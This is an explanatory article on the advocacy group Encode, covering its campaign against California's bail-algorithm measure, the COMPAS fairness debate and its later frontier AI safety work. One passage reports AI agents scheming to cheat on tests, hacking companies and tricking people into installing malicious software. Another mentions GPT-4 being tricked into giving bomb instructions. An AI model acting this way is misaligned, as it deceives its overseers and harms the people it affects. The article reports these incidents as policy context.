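# Encode and its work between algorithmic-justice and frontier-safety advocates

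## What is Encode, and what are the two camps it has worked with?

Encode is a US advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, when she was 15, as Encode Justice, a youth network run by student volunteers. It is now a professional team of ten. In August 2026, its website listed Revanur as founder and president, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen as co-executive directors, Nathan Calvin as general counsel, and six others in policy and operations. Most of the team works in Washington, D.C. They help write bills, lobby for them in state capitals and Congress, and organize coalitions. On September 16, under the name Encode AI, the group joined nineteen other organizations in a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking the Senate for binding safety standards.

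Encode has found allies in two movements that often distrust each other. One fights the harm that automated systems do to people now, above all discrimination. The other tries to prevent catastrophes from the most capable AI models. The group started in the first and has since moved much of its work to the second. Its main turning points were these:

- 2020: Revanur founds Encode Justice to fight Proposition 25, a California ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk scores.
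- 2023: Encode Justice publishes an open letter with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.
- 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the group co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
- 2025: Newsom signs a narrower successor, SB 53, and Congress drops a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Encode had organized against.
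- 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, with Encode's support, and so requires outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices.

### Algorithmic justice and frontier safety

Algorithmic justice is advocacy against discrimination, surveillance and other present harms from automated systems, usually on civil-rights grounds. For example, suppose police arrest a man for a minor offence, and the court deciding his bail uses a pretrial risk-assessment tool, which estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. The tool counts earlier arrests. If police have patrolled his neighbourhood more heavily than others, he has more arrests on file than someone elsewhere who behaved the same way. Even though the software works as its designers intended, his score is higher, the judge keeps him in jail, and he may lose his job before his trial.

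The people at risk in such cases mostly have little power over the institution that uses the software, such as defendants, tenants, job applicants and benefit claimants. Advocates base their case on harms these people have already suffered. In testimony to a US House committee, the linguist Emily Bender listed biased decisions in housing, employment and the justice system, along with the exploitation of workers and the environmental cost of building AI. An essay in Scientific American adds wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. Advocates want regulators to enforce existing discrimination and consumer laws, and they want independent testing and a way for people to seek redress. Sometimes they want an agency not to use the system at all.

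Frontier safety is advocacy to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each law defines these models by its own thresholds, such as the computing power used in training. For example, a person with some biology training may want to grow a dangerous pathogen, but the first attempts fail because published papers leave out much of the practical knowledge. A model that can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong gives this person the help an expert colleague would have given. Most users will never ask for such help, but one who succeeds could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

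Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass casualties, vast damage or loss of human control over AI. Legal definitions set numerical thresholds for it. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The wording mirrors California's AI laws, including SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

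Frontier-safety advocates worry about harm to everyone, including, for many of them, people not yet born. They don't want to wait for a catastrophe to prove the danger, so they rely on indirect evidence: tests of what models can do, trends in their abilities, and near misses. They ask for rules that apply before any harm occurs. *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Encode and its co-signers want Congress to go further by requiring companies to meet standards set by the government and submit to audits.

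There have been more near misses. On September 3, 2026, the lead sponsors of three state frontier laws cited AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). None of these incidents comes near the legal thresholds for catastrophe, but frontier-safety advocates can now argue partly from events, which they could hardly do when the two movements fell out in public.

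### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

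Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots", replied within days. They agreed with several of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also disagreed with the letter about the cause of harm. The summary that accompanies *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes harm to the acts of people and corporations who deploy automated systems. On that view, warning about "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame from companies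 to their machines.

Mitchell put the moral objection more bluntly, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have." Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made the practical objection that focusing on hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from the regulation and enforcement people need now.

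The distraction argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that lawmakers, journalists and funders have limited attention, so time spent on extinction leaves less for discrimination. The second is that AI companies benefit when people discuss extinction, because warnings about how powerful a future product will be also advertise it and put off questions about the present one. The second assumption became easier to believe in May 2023, when more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Discrimination did not appear in the statement. The first assumption is weaker, because alarm about one danger can also make legislators more willing to regulate an industry in general, and which effect is larger would have to be measured. Frontier-safety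 advocates complained in turn that their critics often ridiculed them and rarely explained why uncontrollable AI was impossible or very far off.

Some digital-justice and human-rights experts also resented their lack of standing. In an open letter published by Free Press, a media-policy group, they wrote that they remained marginal in official consultations because they discussed "real and present danger and not science fiction". Some had lost jobs or gone into exile for their work, and they saw former technology executives who had profited from these systems become sought-after critics.

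That grievance resurfaced in November, when the British government held an international AI Safety Summit focused mainly on frontier models. On the first day, twelve organizations and experts who had attended signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to put first the harms that a decade of evidence had already established, in areas such as welfare, migration, policing of workers' time and medical diagnosis. They also complained that only a small part of civil society had been invited. They did not deny that frontier models might be dangerous, but argued that a government that cannot enforce its laws against today's systems will lack the institutions and powers to deal with tomorrow's. The signers included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that itself works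 on extreme risks.

### Why "two camps" is too simple

That mixed list of names illustrates what *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes. The paper calls the two stereotypes "Ethics" and "Alignment" and identifies real differences between the people who fit them. The first is a factual disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People who think it likely will find drastic measures proportionate, while those who think the chance negligible will find the same measures absurd and may start to doubt the good faith of anyone who proposes them. A second difference is in values, as Alignment researchers tend to add up welfare across everyone, including future generations, while Ethics researchers tend to give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

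These two differences need not go together. Someone can care most about the worst-off and also believe that AI may escape control, perhaps expecting the poor to suffer first if it does. Bristow and colleagues list about a dozen other questions that divide people, such as whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. They also name groups that fit neither stereotype: open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians, investors, and people outside the rich countries. The usual labels are misleading too. Bias is hardly a "short-term" problem if it will persist for decades, and using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool doesn't endanger the people it singles out.

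Some people joined with members of the other camp even during the quarrel. In 2023, according to VentureBeat, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement on AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared the statement and added her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention. Nelson later also signed the summit communiqué.

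*Views on AI aren't binary* is a conceptual essay that cites widely but includes no survey, so it does not show how common such mixed views are. Its case for common ground on policy is easier to check. In 2023, the communiqué's signers wrote that companies must not "mark their own homework" and asked for mandatory testing by evaluators independent of industry. In the Senate letter of September 2026, Encode and its co-signers asked for nearly the same thing, citing loss of control. The labels remain useful for organizations, since an organization must decide which bill to spend its budget on.

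### What would count as credibility with both?

Encode's history raises the question of whether one group can be credible to both movements, and what would show it. Here, a group is credible to a movement if people in the movement rely on its word or judgment in matters where they could lose something, which takes more than a good reputation. Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that allies who trust Encode will call to ask about a line they dislike in a bill, and are often persuaded. Outsiders cannot hear those calls, but they can look for other signs, some much stronger than others.

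- Joint signatures are the weakest, because a signature costs little. In the September 2026 letter Encode appears with frontier-safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. None of the twelve signers of the 2023 communiqué is there. The letter is therefore fair evidence of good relations with consumer and democracy groups, and says little about algorithmic justice.
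- Shared drafting means more. In California an outside organization can formally sponsor a bill, which lets it help write the text and take part in the negotiations. An ally who leaves the pen to someone else has to trust that person not to trade away the wrong clause late at night.
- Invitations depend on who sends them. A government or a company may invite a group because it is agreeable, or because its members are young. It is more telling when a civil-rights organization asks a frontier-safety group for advice, or the reverse.
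- Money is ambiguous. A grant shows that the funder has confidence in the group, and it can cost the group the confidence of the funder's critics. Encode names the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, among its supporters.
- The best sign is a cost that a group bears for a cause that matters mainly to the other side. A frontier-safety group would meet this test if it turned down a federal law with strong audits because the same law would cancel state protections against discrimination. So would a civil-rights group that spent its own political favours on safeguards against bioweapons.

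Alliances against a common opponent should count for less on all of these. Revanur said in the same interview that people with very different aims are much easier to rally against an enemy than behind a shared proposal. Two groups that share no other goal may both want to stop Congress from overriding state law, and they can work together on that for months without having to trust each other's priorities.

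## Why did Encode Justice begin with a campaign against bail algorithms?

Sneha Revanur started Encode Justice because a news investigation had convinced her that courtroom software could be biased, and because her state, California, was about to vote on requiring such software in every county. Around 2019, according to *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, a 2021 CNN profile by Metz, she came across a ProPublica article about a program that predicts who will commit crimes. She called it "a very rude awakening." The California measure, Proposition 25, reached the ballot the next year, when she was 15 and too young to vote but able to phone voters.

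She was joining a four-year-old debate among statisticians about what a risk score measures and what would make one fair.

### From a few facts to a recommendation

Dozens of US jurisdictions give their judges a pretrial risk-assessment tool called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. It uses nine facts about a defendant, including age, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, earlier convictions, earlier jail or prison sentences, and missed court dates. Most tools also count earlier arrests, according to *Determining Pretrial Detention by Algorithm* (Blount, 2021), an article for the American Bar Association.

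APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts that use the tool, sets out its simple arithmetic in full. The tool adds up points separately for three outcomes: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Each fact carries points, and those more closely tied to an outcome carry more. Age counts toward the risk of a new arrest but not of missing court, while a missed hearing in the past two years counts toward both. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a yes-or-no "violence flag".

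Each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning scores into recommended conditions, such as release on a promise to return or release with supervision. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant the same scores but different recommendations. Judges are free to ignore the recommendations.

Judges often overrule the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and in Utah, at least, the tool was more lenient than they were. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties that randomly determined whether judges saw a defendant's PSA result. Across 9,855 cases, judges who did not see it released about 18% of defendants without asking for bail, compared with about 24% for judges who did. Even when they saw the result, judges demanded cash bail in 46% of all cases from defendants the tool would have released without it.

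None of this is what most people now call artificial intelligence. A clerk could calculate a PSA score by hand, so the tool falls far outside the frontier AI laws that Encode later worked on. COMPAS, the program in the article that Revanur read, is more complex and less transparent. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, it uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and its maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how it calculates the scores.

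### What ProPublica found

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the reporters' method. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these to criminal records by name and date of birth. For the comparison that became famous, they used 7,214 people they could follow for two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or higher as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

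Among defendants whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. These percentages are its false-positive rates. It made the opposite error more often with white defendants, rating 48% of those whom police did rearrest as low risk, compared with 28% of rearrested Black defendants.

By ProPublica's own counts, COMPAS flagged 2,174 of 3,696 Black defendants (59%) and 854 of 2,454 white ones (35%), so it flagged Black defendants about 1.7 times as often. The ratio is nearly two only among people with no new arrest. People often leave out that condition and wrongly say that the software labelled Black defendants risky twice as often. CNN's profile of Revanur does so, and gives it as the statistic that stuck with her. The overall gap is easier to defend than the gap among people with no new arrest, because police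 rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones, and any tool that predicts rearrest at all will flag more people in a group with more rearrests.

Northpointe used ProPublica's figures to reply that the test was racially neutral. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged. A judge could therefore interpret a flag in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. The company had designed the score to achieve this, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

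ProPublica's central finding has held up in later checks. After the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false flag were still 1.72 times as high for a Black defendant as for a white one. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built their dataset, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rearrest rates by race given above are probably too high for the same reason, but the mistake had little effect on the false-positive rates.

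### How both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe used the same numbers but disagreed about which ones measured fairness. A made-up example shows why no one could have satisfied both definitions of fairness.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and within two years police rearrest 500 people in group A and 250 in group B. A tool performs equally well in both groups by two measures. In each group, it flags 70% of the people whom police later rearrest, and police later rearrest 70% of the people it flags.

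| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 250 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 350 | 175 |
| All flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 150 | 75 |
| All with no new arrest | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 75/750 = 10% |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard, because a flag is equally likely to be right in each group, but badly unfair by ProPublica's, because a person in group A who stays out of trouble is three times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. This happens even though nobody gave the tool any information about group membership. Group A has twice as many people who are arrested again, so the tool flags twice as many of its members. The same share of flags is wrong in both groups, so group A gets twice as many wrong flags. Group A has only 500 members with no new arrest, compared with 750 in group B, so the rate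 of wrong flags among those members is three times as high.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group whom police rearrest. PPV is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest, and FNR is the share of rearrested people whom the tool did not flag. In the example, the last two terms are the same for both groups. The first term is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B, so group A's false-positive rate has to be three times group B's.

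Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. The conflict disappears only when the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. They also point out that the theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including human judgment. A judge who assesses defendants by instinct faces the same trade-off, although there is no downloadable record of her errors to count. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for keeping cash bail.

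A tool can equalize the false-positive rates, but both ways of doing so have drawbacks. One way is to flag fewer people in group A. In the example, lowering that group's rate to 10% would allow only 50 wrong flags. If 70% of flags must still be right, the tool can flag about 167 people in group A and will catch about 117 of the 500, down from 350. The other way is to let a flag mean different things in different groups. Chouldechova tried this with the Broward data, changing how the scores were read until they were wrong equally often for both races. The share of correct flags stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. But this approach can mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race.

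Uneven policing can raise one defendant's score, and it can also distort the base rates of whole groups. Suppose that 500 people in each group commit a new offence, and that police catch all of them in group A but only half in group B. The table would look the same, but its "no new arrest" row for group B would now include 250 people who had reoffended. Chouldechova acknowledges the problem, citing FBI figures that police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If detection differs by race, any fairness test that relies on arrests, including ProPublica's, will be misleading. Arrest data alone are not enough to work out how much detection differs in Broward County or in California.

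### SB 10 and Proposition 25

California's politicians had taken up risk scores to get rid of cash bail. Under cash bail, a defendant leaves a sum with the court and gets it back by appearing when required. Most people who can't afford the sum go to a bail agent, who typically charges 10% and keeps it even if the court drops the case. Blount puts the average bail in California at $50,000, which makes the typical fee $5,000. A defendant who can't afford the fee waits in jail, although the law presumes her innocent. Waiting in jail also changes how cases end. In the California counties that Human Rights Watch studied, 70 to 90% of people accused of misdemeanours and low-level felonies pleaded guilty to get out before their first possible trial date.

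Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10, which abolished cash bail, in August 2018. Pislar and Puleo (2020), in *Proposition 25*, a law-school review of the measure, set out how it would have worked:

- Police or jails would release people arrested for most misdemeanours within 12 hours of booking, without any assessment.
- A new pretrial office attached to each court would assess everyone else with an approved tool and rate them low, medium or high risk.
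- Low-risk people would go free, with no payment. Courts would write local rules on which medium-risk people to release.
- High-risk people, and anyone arrested for a serious or violent felony, would stay in jail until their first hearing. There they would have to overcome a presumption that no condition of release was safe enough.

The bail industry immediately began collecting signatures against SB 10. It needed 365,880 and submitted 576,822. The petition suspended the law and sent it to voters as Proposition 25, on which a "no" vote would overturn the law and keep cash bail.

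Supporters of a "yes" vote argued that freedom before trial should not depend on money. The official *Proposition Summary* (2020) lists the president of Californians for Safety and Justice and the district attorney of Contra Costa County among the signers of the argument in favour. A campaign spokesman told Local News Matters that judges were already using their discretion and "hiding behind a cash bail schedule". If recommendations were published, the public could at least see which judges departed from them.

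Researchers expected the law to free people sooner. California Policy Lab's *Prop 25 Would Lead to More People Being Released Before Their Arraignments* estimated that the share of cases eligible for release before a first hearing would rise from 44% to 59% in San Francisco and from 63% to 66% in Sonoma County. The nonpartisan Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) estimated in *Pretrial Reform in California* (2020) that about 142,500 people booked for misdemeanours would get out faster, while about 3,000 people booked for felonies would wait longer. But the faster misdemeanour releases would come from the 12-hour rule, which involves no algorithm. PPIC could not estimate what scores people would get or how judges would use them, which was the disputed part of the law. It expected Black Californians to be 12 percentage points more likely than others to be held for an assessment, because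 police book them for felonies more often.

Human Rights Watch opposed both the bail industry and Proposition 25. It argued that risk-assessment tools would reproduce the bias of past policing while appearing scientific. It also objected that whoever controlled a tool could move the cutoff between medium and high risk, and so jail as many people as they liked. It warned that judges who had kept people in jail by setting bail they couldn't afford could simply order them held instead. It wanted the legislature to require release for most misdemeanours and lower-level felonies, guarantee real hearings for everyone else, and ban the tools.

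Bail companies objected that SB 10 would put them out of business, and their allies among sheriffs and prosecutors warned that it would put criminals back on the street. Others on the "no" side feared that the law would jail too many people, but both groups could use the civil-rights argument that the algorithms were biased. The No on 25 campaign wrote on its website that algorithms might be adequate for recommending songs but were "biased and flawed when it comes to justice". The president of the NAACP's state conference and the director of a crime victims' group both signed the ballot argument against the measure.

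New Jersey offered some evidence on who was right, since it had nearly abolished cash bail under a 2014 law and let judges decide based on assessed risk. Pislar and Puleo report that its jails held about 6,200 fewer people in 2018 than in 2012, though that period starts before the law. The Black share of those in jail stayed at 54%. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reports that a national database covering more than 1,000 counties showed little evidence that the tools reduced either jailing or racial disparities. This record casts doubt on the prediction that SB 10 would lead to more jailing, but it supports the worry that the law would leave racial gaps in place.

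Experts were also turning against the tools by the time Revanur got involved. A group of 27 academics, from universities including MIT and Harvard, had withdrawn their support, objecting that the tools treated the chance of any arrest as the danger of violence. The Pretrial Justice Institute, for years the leading advocate of risk-based release, wrote "We made a mistake" when it withdrew its own support in February 2020.

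In November, 56% of voters rejected the measure, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), a notice from a privacy-rights group. Cash bail remained in place. PPIC had found that 49 of California's 58 counties were already using risk-assessment tools alongside bail, and the vote did not require them to stop. EFF, a digital-rights group that took no position on the measure, made this point after the election and said that neither outcome would have produced a fair system.

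The legislature and the courts did more than the vote to change how bail and the tools worked. A separate state law, *CA SB36*, required pretrial agencies to test their tools at least every three years and publish the results. California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25’s Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* describes a California Supreme Court decision that has required judges since August 2020 to consider what a defendant can afford when they set bail. Counties kept using the tools, and by 2025 at least 35 used one of them, the PSA, according to state figures reported by the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025).

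### What sixteen teenagers could do about it

Revanur recruited 15 other teenage volunteers, most of whom she knew through school. They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and called and texted voters. Mrudula Rapaka, a high-school student in Virginia, saw Revanur's posts on Instagram and spent her free time phoning Californians for the campaign, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*.

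They can have had very little effect on the result. The measure lost by about 13 percentage points. Judging by California's signature rules, some 7.3 million people voted in the 2014 election for governor, and even at that turnout, which would be low for a presidential year, 13 points is more than 900,000 votes. If each of the sixteen had talked 500 people out of voting yes, that would have been 8,000 votes. Blount attributes the defeat to the "unlikely marriage" between the bail industry and civil-rights groups, and does not mention Encode Justice. Large organizations already opposed the measure. The Christian Science Monitor names Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), though according to EFF, the ACLU's Northern California branch thought neither outcome fair.

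Encode Justice wrote that it "helped defeat" a measure to expand the use of biased algorithms, in coalition with other California groups. That modest description is accurate, including the word "expand", because the vote stopped a statewide mandate but did not remove any tool from a courtroom. The result also kept in business the companies that had forced the vote.

The group gained more from the campaign than it contributed. A ballot measure has a date and a yes-or-no vote, so beginners could learn to organize without first having to get a bill introduced. They also won, alongside organizations many times their size. Revanur concluded that bail software was one case of a wider civil-rights problem, and kept the group going.

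### From courtrooms to classrooms

In 2021 Encode Justice merged with Data4Humanity, a smaller student group, which helped bring it to about 250 volunteers. It turned mainly to facial recognition. Its objection was similar to the one it had made about bail algorithms. The software made more mistakes with people of colour, and police had wrongly arrested several Black men because of it. This time the volunteers also had a personal stake, because schools were buying the technology for security cameras and remote exams. Damilola Awofisayo, who became the group's director of external affairs, had received an ID card with another camper's face on it at a summer camp because the software matched her to the wrong picture.

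In September 2021 the group joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement, a Massachusetts youth organization, in a week of action for a state ban on facial recognition in schools. Students urged people to contact local officials and post their support online. In Minneapolis, members spoke at a public hearing before the city barred its police and other departments from using the technology. Metz links the hearing to the ban, which gives the group a stronger claim to influence than it had in California, though a hearing has many speakers. Members also worked on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State, and lobbied in Washington, D.C., for a national ban. They were unpaid volunteers, and the work was funded by grants that included $5,000 from the We Are Family Foundation.

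The Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to expose harms from AI, approached Encode Justice. The League's research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told CNN that it got to know the group in the autumn of 2020, while looking for youth organizations to work with on algorithms in education. The two groups planned a way for people to report harm from AI systems, but it had not launched when CNN's profile appeared.

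Encode Justice also supported an AI Bill of Rights. The White House published a nonbinding blueprint for one in October 2022, with principles that included protection from algorithmic discrimination and a human alternative to automated decisions. These issues were familiar to a group that had started with bail scores, and supporting a bill of rights carried little risk because every algorithmic-justice organization it worked with wanted much the same.

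By then the group had standing in that movement as an organizer of young people. The League had sought it out and the ACLU of Massachusetts was willing to run a campaign with it, but neither relied on it to draft or negotiate laws. Kade Crockford, who directs the ACLU branch's technology work, called its tracking of legislation "very sophisticated" but described the older organizations as the ones with guidance to offer. Costanza-Chock's reason for the partnership was that the people most affected should lead, which in schools means students. Encode Justice's members could speak for themselves about school cameras in a way they could never speak for defendants in a California jail.

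## Why did Encode Justice take up catastrophic AI risk?

Encode Justice took up catastrophic risk in 2023, after ChatGPT convinced Revanur that AI would become far more capable than she had expected. The group kept its older causes and argued that the same laws could deal with both those and catastrophic risk.

Encode Justice's public statements show its agenda widening to include catastrophic risk between June 2021 and October 2023. In June 2021, according to The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021), the group was moving on to software that watches students during exams and systems that try to pick out students likely to be violent. On April 30, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the group published an open letter on AI risks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy lists the letter's seven demands, which include a voice for young people, audits of AI products and redress for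 harm. One demand uses the frontier-safety term "human-aligned", but none refers to catastrophe or loss of control. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to members of Congress from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, raised both concerns that October. If AI surpassed humans at most tasks, the two organizations wrote, "we may struggle to control it altogether".

### What changed Revanur's mind

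In late 2023, Revanur explained the change to Drollette in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*. She said that "many new and unanticipated risks of catastrophic harm" had become apparent over the previous year, and that groups like hers were shifting toward preparing for them without losing sight of the harms people already faced. In February 2024, she discussed what the Future of Life Institute's podcast page, *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024), calls "the illusory divide between AI ethics and AI safety".

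That month she told The Ink (2024), in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, that disinformation software gives a better tool to people who were already lying, whereas help with making weapons could give people abilities they had never had.

She and her colleagues repeatedly cited two examples. People had tricked GPT-4 into giving instructions for making bombs, and software meant for discovering drugs could design tens of thousands of lethal chemical agents, though someone would still have had to make them. Both are reasons to worry about misuse, but neither involves a system escaping human control, the danger that the October letter described as existential.

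In 2026 Revanur gave 80,000 Hours a more personal explanation. In 2020 she had expected society to hand more and more authority to AI, and had feared that people would overestimate the systems and defer to biased or unreliable software because it was efficient. Friends tried to reason with her about AI's future, at first without much effect. ChatGPT came out in her first year of college, and using language models every day left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been. She now worries more that society is underestimating what AI will be able to do.

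The two accounts agree on timing. In TIME's 2023 profile *Sneha Revanur*, Revanur describes noticing early that year that her friends used ChatGPT for everything, including breakup texts and emails to professors. The accounts also share the premise that the bail software she opposed in 2020 and the systems she fears now both involve people handing decisions to machines they cannot properly check.

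Her accounts agree less on what she had learned. In 2023 she called the risks "unanticipated", and her statements that year and the next describe a group adding newly discovered dangers to its list. But plenty of people had anticipated these risks. By her 2026 account, she had been too sceptical of AI's abilities to take such warnings seriously, and she now ranks the dangers differently. An ally in algorithmic justice had reason to care about the difference, because a partner that adds a concern will probably keep its old ones, while one that comes to think another danger is worse may eventually move its staff.

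Each version also suited its audience. In 2023 Revanur led a network that had formed around discrimination and surveillance, and in 2026 she was talking to an organization whose listeners included many who already worried about catastrophe. This may explain what she left out, though it does not make either account insincere.

Revanur's change of mind does not explain why a network of about 900 students also took up catastrophic risk. The timing was favourable, as Congress was considering broad AI legislation, and Revanur told Drollette that the group owed much of its visibility to an "explosion of interest" in AI. The group also gained a prominent partner in the Future of Life Institute.

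### One licence for two kinds of danger

The two organizations published their letter on October 25, 2023, a week before the British summit. They asked for a federal licensing system similar to the one Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had outlined in September.

The senators' *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced in full in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people could sue if a system violated their privacy or civil rights.

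Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted independent evaluators to test for bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The most capable models would get the strictest scrutiny. Before deploying an advanced system, its developer would have to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The senators would have required companies to run testing programmes, while the letter's signers also wanted a system's release to depend on the results.

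Suppose one company asks an agency for a licence to sell facial recognition cameras to schools, and another asks the same agency for a licence to release a successor to GPT-4. The camera company needs a licence because of how schools will use its product. Evaluators check whether the software misidentifies dark-skinned students more often, but have little reason to check whether it could escape human control. The other company needs a licence because its model is so capable, and evaluators test the model for discrimination as well as for risks from weapons and loss of control.

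Putting the burden of proof on developers would help both movements, because each has trouble getting evidence. A defendant who suspects that a risk score is biased usually can't prove it, because the company holds the data and may refuse to explain its method, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Frontier-safety advocates can't point to victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If companies had to make their case before release, neither group would have to wait for a leaked file or a disaster to get evidence.

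The letter left the hardest parts of this to the future agency. The dispute over COMPAS had shown that definitions of "fair" can conflict, so the agency would have had to choose one. There was also no accepted test to show that a highly capable model would stay under control. The agency might therefore have refused almost every advanced system if it was strict, or accepted extensive but inconclusive results if it was lenient.

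Licensing also conflicted with some of what algorithmic-justice advocates wanted, because a licence would allow the use of technologies they wanted banned. Human Rights Watch had asked California to ban risk-assessment tools. Encode Justice had campaigned in 2021 to ban facial recognition in schools, and the senators used facial recognition as their example of something to license. A school district that bought a licensed camera could have answered its critics by pointing to the federal approval.

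Each camp could also support only the half it cared about. The Center for AI Policy worked on catastrophic risk, and its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* lists five elements that the group "wholeheartedly" supported. The first is licences for models like GPT-4, and none mentions facial recognition or discrimination. Congress never enacted the framework.

### AI 2030

Encode Justice published a much broader programme, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), on May 16, 2024, days before the next international AI summit, held in Seoul. It made 22 demands of governments and companies, grouped under five calls to action. All five writers were 22 or younger.

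| Call to action | Number of demands | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust and human connection | 9 | Label AI-generated content and political ads; limit deepfakes; let people opt out of AI systems |
| Protect rights and freedoms | 4 | Publish impact assessments; require independent audits for discrimination; give people redress |
| Secure our economic future | 3 | Fund AI that assists workers; set up a global retraining fund; consider a universal basic income |
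| Ban fully autonomous weapons | 2 | Agree on a treaty; invest in AI for peacekeeping |
| Cooperate internationally | 4 | Create a global authority and a research institute; regulate advanced models at home; share the benefits |

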